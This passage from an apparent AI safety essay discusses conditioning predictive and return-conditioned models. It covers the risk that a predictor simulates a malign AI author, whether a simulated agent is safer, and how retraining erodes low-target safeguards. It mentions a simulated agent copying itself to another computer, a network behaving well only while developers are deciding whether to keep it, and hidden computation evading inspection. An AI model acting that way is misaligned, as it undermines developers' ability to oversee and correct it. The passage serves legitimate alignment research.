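Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) apply a similar argument to language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They consider a powerful model that only predicts text. If a user asks it for work far beyond human ability, the most likely author of such work may be an advanced AI system, perhaps one with harmful aims. The model would then produce what that system would write.

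Some invented numbers illustrate how this could happen. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99.9% probability to a human author and 0.1% to an AI author. If 10% of humans and half of AI systems could write a competent paper, asking for one raises the probability of an AI author to only about 0.5%. If one human in a million and one AI system in a hundred could write a brilliant paper, asking for one raises it to about 91%. To reduce this risk, Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking for abilities that humans plausibly have and giving the model other evidence that the author is human.

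This advice works only if the imitation reading is roughly right. Evidence about the author changes what a predictor writes, but a model with its own aims could understand that evidence and still pursue those aims.

### Is a simulated agent any safer?

A critic can reply that the distinction between simulator and agent doesn't matter once the simulation is good enough. If a model perfectly predicts a dangerous agent's actions and a program carries them out, the effects are the same as if the agent were there. If the simulated agent would copy itself to another computer, the model outputs the commands for doing so, and the computer runs them whether or not the model itself has that goal.

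*Using predictors in corrigible systems* accepts most of this. It agrees that instructions that would lead to catastrophe if people followed them are equally bad whether they come from an ideal predictor or an ordinary reinforcement learner, but argues that a predictor is less likely to produce them by accident. A predictor would do so only in response to a very badly chosen request, while a strong maximiser tends to find strange solutions by default. An ideal predictor also has no incentive to hide its computation, so researchers who inspect it might detect the dangerous plan.

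The point about accidents is weaker for return-conditioned models than for predictors in general, because their users routinely ask for the highest return they can think of, and such requests are the most likely to select corrupted episodes. The point about hidden computation is stronger, but it depends on the network being close to an ideal predictor, which is the question in dispute.

The distinction still matters in practice before anything goes wrong. If the danger comes from a simulated player, a different target may select a harmless one, and developers can test this with little effort by running the same weights with many targets. If it comes from the network's own goal, changing the target may have no effect, or the network may behave well only while its behaviour affects whether developers keep using it.

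Retraining can remove this advantage without giving the network any new motive. In the example with two actions, a request to fail mostly produced action B at first, but after ten rounds of retraining it produced almost the same play as a request to succeed. If that play had been dangerous, setting a low target would no longer have helped. To keep low targets as a safeguard, developers would have to keep suitable low-scoring play in the training data and check every few rounds that low targets still produce it.
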